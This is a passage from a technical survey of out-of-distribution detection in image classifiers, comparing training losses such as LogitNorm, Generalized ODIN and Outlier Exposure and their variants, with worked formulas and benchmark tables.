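| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
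|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

LogitNorm improves the detection of far-OOD inputs on all four sets of known classes, but it improves near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10. On the other three sets, its near-OOD detection is slightly worse than that of cross-entropy. One plausible reason is that a picture gets a short logit vector when it lacks the features the network has learned, and a new class that resembles a known one has many of those features.

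Ding and colleagues show that under LogitNorm, the features of the training pictures vary almost entirely along a few directions, which probably discards information that could separate similar classes. They also show that the length of the logit vector is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector. Dividing by the logit length therefore amounts to dividing by the features' distance from the origin, and they argue that this draws features towards the origin.

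ELogitNorm divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the decision boundaries, the surfaces where the top class ties with another class. If w_i are the last-layer weights of class i, this distance is

D = the average, over all other classes i, of (f_top − f_i) / ‖w_top − w_i‖

This removes the need for τ because training can set the overall scale of the logits. If all the last-layer weights and biases grow by the same factor, the logits grow with them but the boundaries do not move.

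ELogitNorm recovers most of the near-OOD detection performance that LogitNorm lost, but it still doesn't outperform cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. It also avoids most of LogitNorm's drop in classification accuracy. After 200 passes through the CIFAR-100 training set, accuracy was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with ELogitNorm.

### Generalized ODIN's output layer

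Generalized ODIN, whose rule for choosing the size of the pixel shift needs only known pictures, also replaces the classifier's last layer. Hsu and colleagues start from the observation that a classifier's probabilities assume that the input belongs to one of its classes. Write d for the event that the picture x is in-distribution. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(y | d, x) = p(y, d | x) / p(d | x)

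An ordinary classifier outputs only the left-hand side. Suppose an unknown picture has a probability of 0.1 of being in-distribution and a probability of 0.09 of being both in-distribution and a cat. The classifier then outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.09/0.1 = 90%, although both numbers on the right-hand side are low. The numerator would be a better score, because it is low for unknown pictures and still identifies the most likely class.

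Learning the numerator or the denominator directly would require examples of unknown pictures. Hsu and colleagues instead build a division into the network and hope that training makes its two parts behave like the two probabilities. The logit of class i becomes

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

The divisor g(x) is a single number between 0 and 1 that all classes share. The network computes it from the features with one extra linear layer and a sigmoid, which maps any number into that range. h_i can be the usual weighted sum of the features, the negative of the squared distance from the features to a learned centre for class i, or the cosine of the angle between the features and the weights of class i. The training loss is still cross-entropy on the softmax of the f_i. At test time the detector uses either the largest h_i or g as its score, instead of the quotients f_i.

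The probability formula is only an analogy, because its quotient is already a probability, whereas h_i/g is a logit that still has to pass through the softmax. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure encourages the intended split but does not guarantee it.

The divisor g should be high for known pictures and low for unknown ones, but training does not push it up for known pictures. Lowering g reduces the loss on every correctly classified training picture, because it widens the lead of the correct logit. For example, if the correct class has an h of 0.9 and every other class has 0.1, the correct logit leads by 1.6 when g = 0.5 and by 8 when g = 0.1. The argument for the method is that the pressure to lower g is weaker for typical pictures. A typical picture easily gets a high h for its class, so its loss is already small and there is little pressure to lower g. An unusual picture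 gets a lower h, so the pressure is stronger. If that pattern extends beyond the training set, g will be lower still for unknown pictures.

With CIFAR-10 or house numbers as the known classes, both g and the largest h_i detected unknown pictures better than the same network without the divisor. With CIFAR-100, g and the weighted-sum version of h failed. Both improved greatly when Hsu and colleagues added strong dropout, which randomly switches off 70% of the features during training. They therefore suspect that overfitting caused the failure. The same dropout made the distance and cosine versions of h worse, so what the divisor learns depends on details unrelated to the probability formula, such as dropout.

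The cosine version was the most robust. Combined with the pixel shift, it lowered a DenseNet's FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet pictures from the MSP's 52.6% to 4.2% for CIFAR-10, and from 77.7% to 6.7% for CIFAR-100. On house numbers, it lowered the FPR95 for CIFAR-100 from 81.1% to 23.0%. But the new layer reduced a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.5% to 75.8%.

The gains again disappeared when only the class was new. In the DomainNet experiment, the cosine version raised the AUROC for sketches of the known classes from the MSP's 75.5% to 84.5%. For photographs of new classes, it lowered the AUROC from 75.1% to 69.8%, about as much as ODIN did, even though its output layer is designed to estimate whether a picture belongs to the known classes.

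Wei and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 25.2% for Generalized ODIN and 15.7% for LogitNorm on CIFAR-10. Their six unknown sets contained no near-OOD classes, so the comparison does not test this weakness.

### A confidence output trained with hints

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add an output that estimates how likely the network is to be right. The training pictures have no confidence labels, so they let the network receive part of the correct answer during training in exchange for a penalty. They compare this to an exam in which students may ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. A good strategy is to ask only on questions they would probably get wrong, so the number of hints shows how unsure a student was.

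The network has a second branch next to the class probabilities p, which outputs a number c between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses a mixture of the prediction and the correct answer:

p′_i = c · p_i + (1 − c) · y_i

Here y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With c = 1 the network gets no help, and with c = 0 it receives the whole answer. To make help costly, the loss includes a penalty with weight λ:

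L = −log p′_y − λ log c

For a single picture with a fixed p_y, calculus gives the value of c that minimises this loss. It is λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p_y)), or 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. With λ = 0.5:

| Probability of the correct class | Best c | Loss with the hint | Loss without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.608 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.843 | 1.609 |

The output c therefore learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the correct class, which makes it a predictor of mistakes on known classes. This fits DeVries and Taylor's toy experiment with two noisy classes in a plane, in which c was low where points of the two classes mixed. To detect unknown images with c, they rely on those images resembling the ones the network gets wrong.

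The method needed three additions to work. With a fixed λ, c often drifted to 1 for every picture during training. DeVries and Taylor therefore set a budget β for the average of −log c, and after each training step they raise λ if the average is above β and lower it if it is below. They used β = 0.3, which corresponds to a typical c of about 0.74. The network also tended to rely on hints instead of learning difficult class boundaries, so they give hints on only half of each batch. Once a large network classifies every training picture correctly, the budget rule keeps lowering λ, and c falls on easy pictures. They therefore make strong random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping them and masking out patches, to keep some of them difficult.

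With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and a mixture of TinyImageNet pictures and scenes as the unknown ones, using c instead of the MSP lowered the FPR95 from 41.6% to 19.2% for a VGG13 network and from 40.9% to 28.9% for a DenseNet. The results on random noise were erratic. On Gaussian noise, VGG13's FPR95 rose from 31.1% to 84.1%, while the DenseNet's fell from 66.1% to 57.3%. Noise doesn't resemble pictures that are difficult to classify, so training doesn't specifically make c low on it.

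DeVries and Taylor also use mistakes to choose the threshold when no unknown pictures are available. On held-out pictures from the known classes, they pick the threshold that best separates the correctly classified ones from the misclassified ones. They judge it by the average of two error rates, the share of known pictures flagged and the share of unknown pictures accepted. For VGG13 this average was 10.8%, compared with 9.1% when they tuned the threshold on real unknown pictures. The threshold chosen from mistakes was always stricter, so it flags more known pictures. The method also works with the MSP, where it raised the average error by at most 0.6 percentage points, less than it did with c. For the DenseNet, the MSP with this threshold had a lower average error than c, at 11.8% against 12.7%.

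### A margin in place of cross-entropy

A margin loss, unlike cross-entropy, stops rewarding a wider gap between the correct logit and the others once the gap is wide enough. The standard version for several classes adds up, over the wrong classes i,

max(0, m − (f_y − f_i))

where m is the margin. With m = 1, the logits (2, 0) and (4, 0) both cost nothing, while (0.4, 0) costs 0.6. A correct picture with a sufficient lead no longer affects training, and there is no reward for making its logits longer.

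Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, propose high error margin (HEM) loss, a margin loss designed to avoid the training problems of earlier ones. They report that it does better than cross-entropy on a range of tasks, including rejecting unknown classes.

The margin can help with rare classes as well as overconfidence, since each class can have its own margin. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) sets the margin of a class with n training examples to C/n^(1/4), where C is a constant. A class with 16 examples then gets a margin five times as wide as a class with 10,000. Spratling and Schütt's HEM+ also sets its margins by class size.

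HEM lowers accuracy on the known classes by about 1%. Most of the unknown test sets were synthetic or far from the training classes, so the results provide little evidence about near-OOD inputs. Separate improvements in rejection and rare-class accuracy also don't show that a detector can tell a rare class from an unknown one, which requires a test with both kinds of input.

Spratling and Schütt also read LogitNorm as a kind of margin loss. With τ = 0.04, a lead of 0.3 between two normalised logits becomes a lead of 7.5 in the softmax. If the correct class has this lead over each of nine other classes, the loss is only 0.005, so a larger lead can barely reduce it. Both methods may therefore help because training stops increasing the lead once a picture is classified correctly by a wide enough margin.

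### Four general-purpose losses compared

Most of these papers compare their own new loss with a cross-entropy baseline that their authors also trained. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) had no new method to promote. For *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, they trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, with four established losses, five times per setting, and tested it on OpenOOD's near and far sets.

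Three of the losses are alternatives to ordinary cross-entropy. Prototype loss gives each class a learned point in feature space, computes the class probabilities from the distances to these points, and pulls each picture towards the point of its class. Triplet loss compares a picture with one from the same class and one from another class, and requires the squared distance to the second to exceed the squared distance to the first by at least 1. Average-precision loss ranks the pictures by their score for each class and favours rankings that put pictures of that class above all the others.

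| Known classes | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.6% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.9% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.2% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
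| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.0% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.2% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.7% | 82.5% | 90.5% |

Plain cross-entropy was the most consistent. The triplet and average-precision losses did slightly better at detection on CIFAR-10, but not with more classes. Triplet loss did worst there, probably because useful triplets are harder to find among many classes.

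The comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the score, because the losses were not all tested with the same score. Triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training picture, and the others used the MSP or the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. For cross-entropy and prototype loss, Genç and colleagues chose between the MSP and the entropy on a validation set that included unknown pictures, an advantage the other two losses did not have. They tested only one network architecture. They also reported only AUROCs, so the losses could rank differently at a fixed threshold.

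The comparison did not include losses designed for OOD detection, such as LogitNorm, so a specialized loss could still help. But the result weakens a common argument for replacing cross-entropy, that it doesn't force images of the same class to lie close together and far from other classes. Prototype and triplet losses are meant to do this, yet they brought no consistent gain.

The two groups' cross-entropy results also show how much the baseline matters. Both trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and used the same benchmark, yet the far-OOD AUROC was 77.8% for Ding and colleagues and 80.5% for Genç and colleagues, who used a different learning rate and scored inputs by the entropy instead of the MSP. That difference of 2.7 points is more than two-thirds as large as the 3.8 points that LogitNorm gained over cross-entropy in Ding and colleagues' test. When Ding and colleagues used their cross-entropy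 network but scored inputs by the distance to nearby training pictures, the AUROC was 82.4% for far-OOD and 80.2% for near-OOD inputs, both higher than LogitNorm's with the MSP.

To show that a new loss is needed, a paper should therefore compare it with a well-tuned cross-entropy network and a good post-hoc score. ELogitNorm beats this baseline on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, with 84.5%, and both LogitNorm versions beat it on CIFAR-10. The evidence for a new loss is much weaker on near-OOD inputs, where plain cross-entropy has the highest AUROC on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 in the two tables of OpenOOD results above.

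## Training on auxiliary outliers

Auxiliary outliers are images from outside the known classes, added to training because ordinary training includes none. An extra term in the loss trains the network to respond to them differently from images of known classes. The method works only if the network also responds this way to kinds of unknown images that were not in its training data.

### The confidence loss and Outlier Exposure

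Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed an early version called the confidence loss. Write x for a known picture of class y, x′ for an outlier, and u for the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Training minimises

average of −log p_y(x) + β · average of KL(u ‖ p(x′))

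The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(u ‖ p) measures how far the prediction p is from the uniform distribution u and is zero when they are equal. The constant β sets the weight of the outliers.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, generalised the idea to

average of L(x, y) + λ · average of L_OE(x′)

where L is the original loss for the task and L_OE is any loss that teaches the model to treat outliers differently. For a classifier that uses the MSP as its score, they chose the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction:

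L_OE = −(1/K) · (log p₁ + … + log p_K)

This equals the divergence in the confidence loss plus log K. The constant doesn't affect training, so for classifiers the two losses are equivalent when β = λ. Outlier Exposure (OE) differs mainly in its outliers. Lee and colleagues recommended generating them near the edge of the known data, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used a large, varied collection of real photographs.

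### What the outlier term does to the logits

The logarithm of p_k is f_k minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so the outlier loss can also be written as

L_OE = log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)) − (f₁ + … + f_K)/K

The derivative of the first term with respect to f_k is p_k, and that of the second is 1/K. The gradient on each logit is therefore

∂L_OE/∂f_k = p_k − 1/K

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an outlier the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The loss is 2.09, compared with a minimum of log 3 = 1.10 for three equal probabilities, and its gradient with respect to the logits is about (0.57, −0.26, −0.30). Training moves the logits against the gradient, so the first falls and the other two rise. A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would change the probabilities to (0.79, 0.14, 0.06). In practice the step changes the network's weights, which also affects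 its output on other pictures.

The entries of the gradient sum to zero, so the outlier term flattens the logits without lowering their overall level. The logits (10, 2, 2) and (2, −6, −6) both have a loss of 5.33, although their energies are −10 and −2.

### The first experiments

Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers. Cross-entropy alone gave an FPR95 of between 44% and 54% on four unknown sets. The confidence loss brought it to 0.1% or less on all of them, including three that the network had not seen in training: TinyImageNet, LSUN scenes and random noise. The results were very different when they swapped the two collections:

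| Unknown pictures, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, confidence loss with house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (seen in training) | 86.3% | 0.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| LSUN scenes | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 97.2% | 96.7% |

The network learned to recognise house numbers but did no better on anything else. Lee and colleagues say this is because house numbers are too narrow a sample of the inputs a CIFAR-10 classifier might receive.

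Hendrycks and colleagues therefore used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. For larger pictures they used ImageNet-22K without the ImageNet-1K images. In most of the image experiments they took a trained Wide ResNet and fine-tuned it for ten passes through the training set with λ = 0.5. They chose λ on separate validation outliers, so the unknown test sets played no part in the tuning. The average AUROCs with the MSP were as follows:

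| Known classes | Before OE | After OE |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Their FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, but they count unknown pictures as the positive class, as Zhang and colleagues do.

The method also worked on text. With sentences from Wikipedia as outliers, the AUROC of a classifier of newsgroup posts rose from 82.7% to 97.7%. The method also helped PixelCNN++, a model that has no classes and estimates how probable a picture is. After training on CIFAR-10, this model gave a higher probability to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures, and its AUROC was 15.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues added a loss that requires outliers to be less probable than known pictures by a margin, and the AUROC rose to 75.8%.

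These experiments are hard to repeat exactly because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it.

### The energy margin loss

OE leaves the overall level of the logits free, and the energy score measures that level. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a loss that acts on the energy E directly. They add to cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1, the term

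L_energy = average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

The first part penalises known pictures only when their energy is above m_in, and the second penalises outliers only when their energy is below m_out. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5.

An outlier with the logits (10, 2, 2) has an energy of −10, which is 5 below m_out, so its loss is 5² = 25. An outlier with the logits (2, −6, −6) has an energy of −2 and a loss of zero, even though the classifier is 99.9% confident about it. This loss doesn't require low confidence on outliers, so the detector has to use the energy as its score instead of the MSP.

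For an outlier that violates the margin, the gradient on logit k is 2(m_out − E) · p_k, so training lowers every logit in proportion to its class's probability. OE instead lowers the logits of classes with a probability above 1/K and raises the others.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet on the same outliers with either the OE loss or the energy loss, and tested it on six out-of-distribution datasets. With the energy loss, the average FPR95 was 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.5% and 58.1% with OE. Accuracy on the known classes was almost the same with both losses. They fine-tuned each network only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

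### An added class for outliers

A simpler approach gives the classifier an extra output for "none of these" and labels every outlier with it. The softmax then covers K + 1 logits, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Two natural scores at test time are 1 − p_{K+1}, the probability that the picture belongs to any known class, and the largest probability among the K known classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried a reject class and found it less competitive than OE with an ordinary classifier. With a reject class, the network needs only to find a boundary between known pictures and outliers, as it does with the other losses, so the single class doesn't have to describe everything outside the known classes.

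### What the losses have in common

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked what each of these methods would compute if training worked perfectly. Two quantities are enough to describe the answer. Let d be the probability that a picture came from the known data rather than from the training outliers. Let c be the probability of its most likely class, given that it came from the known data.

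For OE, imagine that the same picture appears many times in training, as a known picture in a share d of cases and as an outlier in the rest. As a known picture it has class y with some probability q_y, and as an outlier its target for every class is 1/K. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target:

p_y = d · q_y + (1 − d)/K

The MSP of an ideal OE network is therefore d·c + (1 − d)/K. The energy loss is lowest when the energy is the weighted average of the margins, E = d · m_in + (1 − d) · m_out. This energy depends only on d, so ranking pictures by energy is the same as ranking them by d. With an added class, 1 − p_{K+1} equals d, and the largest known-class probability equals d·c. A binary classifier that separates known pictures from outliers also estimates d.

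The difference matters for known pictures that are hard to classify. Take a classifier with ten classes and two pictures:

| | Known picture with two plausible classes | Unknown picture resembling one class |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Score d (energy loss, or 1 − p_{K+1}) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Score d·c (largest known-class probability) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Score d·c + (1 − d)/K (OE) | 0.46 | 0.61 |

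Only the first score ranks the known picture higher. If all known classes are equally likely, c is 1/K and the OE score is 1/K whatever d is, so OE cannot distinguish a completely ambiguous known picture from an outlier, even if the network's features separate them perfectly.

However, d is the right score only if the unknown pictures at test time resemble the training outliers. If they don't, multiplying d by c, which reflects the classifier's uncertainty, can help. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend d·c as the safest choice when nothing is known about future inputs.

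They then trained the methods on the same network, a Wide ResNet, with photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers. All figures are FPR95:

| Training and score | Ideal score | CIFAR-10, average of unknown sets | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average of unknown sets | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | – | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
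| OE, MSP | d·c + (1 − d)/K | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Energy loss, energy | d | 18.6% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% |
| Added class, 1 − p_{K+1} | d | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Added class, largest known-class probability | d·c | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |

The averages of the four outlier methods are within five percentage points of each other and far below the average for cross-entropy. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the energy loss has no advantage over OE here, although it was the only one of the four applied by fine-tuning an already trained classifier.

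The outlier methods did much worse on similar classes. When CIFAR-100 was the known set, they all accepted more CIFAR-10 pictures than plain cross-entropy did, and the scores that estimate d alone did worst. Pictures from the two CIFAR sets probably resemble each other more than either resembles the OpenImages photographs, so a network trained to separate CIFAR-100 from OpenImages classifies CIFAR-10 pictures as known.

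Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a binary classifier and an ordinary classifier together, with shared features but separate outputs. On CIFAR-10, the binary output had an average FPR95 of 19.6%, compared with 23.5% when it had a separate network. With the ordinary output's MSP as the score, FPR95 fell from 53.0% to 29.3%, although that output's loss never involved outliers. Much of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from better features. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary output hardly improved.

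Averaged over five combinations of known classes and outliers, the FPR95 of OE, the added class and the jointly trained binary classifier was between 18.4% and 19.6% with any score that uses d. Beating OE in one comparison is therefore weak evidence that a new outlier loss uses a new principle. The loss may estimate the same d more accurately, or its score may combine d and c differently. The gain may also come from the outliers or the training schedule. A convincing comparison would keep the outliers and training schedule fixed, include an added class or binary classifier, and test more than one score for each network.

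The theory describes ideal networks, and real networks can still differ widely. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases, using 1,600 ImageNet-O pictures as outliers. On photographs of flowers, the FPR95 was 84.7% with OE, 21.2% with the energy loss and 0.1% with an added class.

Part of this gap fits the theory. Some leaf diseases are hard to tell apart, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the leaves must accept many of these ambiguous pictures. That lowers the threshold for OE, whose score includes c, but not for scores based on d alone. Shah also trained the networks differently, fine-tuning the OE network from a finished leaf classifier with a low learning rate, but starting the network with the added class from general ImageNet weights and giving each class its own yes-or-no output. Shah leaves the added class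 out of the ranking and treats it as a rough upper bound, because it had labelled outliers. But OE and the energy loss used the same 1,600 pictures and also treated them all as outliers, so training with the added class used no more information about what was unknown.

### AOE and the outlier's likeness to known classes

OE gives every outlier the same target, with equal probability for each known class. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that this discards useful information. In their example, the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and the outlier is a school bus. The bus resembles a truck much more than a cat, but OE trains the network to treat all three classes as equally likely, which they call over-softening.

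Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure replaces the uniform target with a flattened version of the network's own prediction. It divides the outlier's logits by a temperature T above 1 and applies the softmax to get the target q. The gradient on logit k becomes p_k − q_k when q is held fixed. For the outlier predicted at (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), a temperature of 2 gives the target (0.68, 0.19, 0.12) and a gradient of about (0.22, −0.12, −0.09). The gradient on the top logit is less than half as large as under OE, and the target keeps the classes in their original order.

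AOE learns T during training. One loss term moves q towards the uniform distribution by raising T, and another moves the network's prediction towards q. The joint variant of AOE updates T and the network together, while the alternating variant updates T first and then treats it as a constant. In the experiments, T settled between 1.5 and 2 and then fell slowly. The detector doesn't use T at test time, so AOE adds no computation to scoring a picture.

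The target changes with the prediction. If the network reached q, the next target would be even flatter, and with T above 1 only equal probabilities match their own softened version. AOE therefore slows the flattening but doesn't set a stopping point short of equal probabilities. How much the predictions still reflect an outlier's likeness to the known classes depends on the temperature, the length of training and the influence of the training pictures from those classes.

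Wan and colleagues support the method with a theorem that gives an upper limit on separation, defined as the average confidence on known pictures minus the average confidence on outliers. The limit depends on the average lead of the top logit over the second, for known pictures and for outliers, and on how much the lead varies among outliers. They conclude that shrinking the outliers' lead helps up to a point, after which it reduces the separation. In a second theorem, they derive how softened targets change the lead, and a corollary is that these targets shrink it less than uniform targets do.

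The formula does not support the claim that shrinking can go too far. Apart from an unspecified remainder, the outliers reduce the limit through two terms. With ten classes and a variance of 1, these terms add up to 0.57 when the average lead is 2, 0.32 when it is 1, and 0.15 when it is 0. The limit is therefore highest when the lead disappears, which is the goal of OE. This also follows from the definition, since an outlier's confidence is lowest when all its probabilities are equal. If softened targets help, it is more likely because of how they affect known pictures or outliers of new kinds, neither of which the theorem covers.

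The experiments used ResNet-18 and the OpenOOD test sets. All figures are FPR95 with the MSP:

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | OE | AOE, joint | AOE, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 19.8% | 17.4% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 13.1% | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 30.7% | 30.1% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 54.8% | 46.1% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 52.6% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
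| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.2% | 33.1% | 34.6% |

AOE improves on OE in every row. For CIFAR-100, Wan and colleagues report a gain of 9.11 points on far-OOD inputs with the alternating variant and 0.64 points on near-OOD inputs with the joint variant, but neither variant achieved both gains.

The CIFAR-100 networks detected near-OOD inputs better than far-OOD ones, which reverses the usual order. The auxiliary outliers were probably the reason. They came from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the two near-OOD test sets. The outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images had no classes in common, but they had the same style.

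The far-OOD gain also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, the joint variant gained 8.7 points with ResNet-18, 2.1 with a DenseNet and only 1.3 with a Wide ResNet, on which OE already did much better.

A control experiment raises doubts about the explanation. Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about likeness. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the far-OOD FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's gain, and the near-OOD result was 30.4%, about the same as AOE's. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from using non-uniform targets of any kind. The rest may come from preserving likeness, but the far-OOD results varied by two to four points between training runs, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

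Wan and colleagues note that if the auxiliary outliers are very different from all known classes, the softened predictions may be nearly uniform anyway, and AOE then has little advantage over OE.

### RecOE and its two feature subspaces

OE, the energy loss and AOE all act on the logits. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) works with the features instead. Its method, RecOE, learns one subspace in which known pictures vary most and another in which the outliers vary most. A picture is probably known if the first subspace describes its features better than the second.

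RecOE scales each feature vector to length 1 and subtracts an average, computed separately for known pictures and outliers. Call the result z. A matrix U with k perpendicular columns of length 1 defines a subspace, and UUᵀz is the closest point to z within it. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between them:

R(z) = ‖z − UUᵀz‖²

With R_in for the subspace of the known pictures and R_out for that of the outliers, the score is

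S = R_out − R_in

Suppose the feature vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), both averages are zero, the known subspace is the first axis and the outlier subspace is the second. The 0.6 lies outside the known subspace, so R_in = 0.6² = 0.36. The 0.8 lies outside the outlier subspace, so R_out = 0.8² = 0.64. The score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which suggests a known picture.

The loss adds three terms to cross-entropy. The first lowers each picture's error in its own subspace. The second penalises an error below a margin m in the other subspace, and the third penalises directions shared by the two subspaces. Training adjusts the subspaces and the network together, so the features themselves move apart. For ImageNet-1K, Shen and colleagues set m to 5. Subtracting an average of unit-length vectors from a unit-length vector gives a squared length of at most 4, so no picture's error can reach this margin, and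 the second term stays active throughout training.

They compared RecOE with other methods on a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis++ is a distance score on scaled features that uses no outliers to train the network:

| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet-1K FPR95 | ImageNet-1K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.2% | 90.6% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 19.6% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 88.1% |
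| OE | 13.8% | 97.5% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| Energy loss | 18.2% | 90.9% | 66.9% | 79.9% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 98.7% | 36.3% | 91.1% |

RecOE has by far the lowest error rates, and its accuracy on the known classes is about the same as OE's. In a separate comparison with ImageNet-1K as the known classes, its FPR95 on near-OOD inputs was 41.2%, against 63.3% for the next best method. On far-OOD inputs, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better, with 27.9% against RecOE's 31.5%. On CIFAR-10, training with RecOE took 18% longer per pass than training with OE.

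The gain was much less clear when known pictures and outliers came from the same source. Shen and colleagues took 100 classes of ImageNet-1K as known and 800 others as outliers. RecOE lowered the FPR95 from OE's 69.2% to 63.6%, but it ranked pictures worse overall, with the AUROC falling from 85.8% to 80.8%. In the main ImageNet experiment, the outliers came from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and some of RecOE's advantage there may depend on the greater variety of outliers.

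The outlier subspace contributes less than RecOE's design suggests. With only the subspace for known pictures, in both training and testing, the FPR95 on ImageNet-1K was 38.2%, compared with 36.3% for the full method. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.0 points between training runs. With only the outlier subspace, the FPR95 was 76.6%. The term that separates the two groups matters more than the outlier subspace, as removing that term raised the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 29.2%.

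RecOE's score compares known pictures with outliers and ignores the class probabilities, so in Bitterwolf and colleagues' terms it is closer to an estimate of d than to OE's mixture of d and c. RecOE beats OE by a wide margin in the two main tests. But Shen and colleagues did not test the natural baselines, an added class or a binary classifier trained on the same outliers, so their results don't show whether subspaces estimate d better than a single extra output does.

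All known classes also share one subspace. As with cross-entropy, rare classes contribute little to the loss, so their pictures could have large reconstruction errors and look like outliers. Shen and colleagues did not measure detection separately for each class, and they suggest future work should do so.

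## Collecting, mixing and synthesising outliers for training

Researchers obtain outliers for training by collecting pictures from the web, mixing or altering those pictures, or generating new ones from the known classes.

### Why outliers near the known data help

Lee and colleagues, who proposed the confidence loss, used a two-dimensional example to show that the position of the outliers matters. The known data were two clouds of points, one per class, in a square from −50 to 50 on each axis. They trained a small network with the confidence loss and 100 outliers. When the outliers covered the whole square, the network was still overconfident around the two clouds. When the outliers came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the clouds and gave both classes equal probability in the rest of the large square, including where it had seen no outliers.

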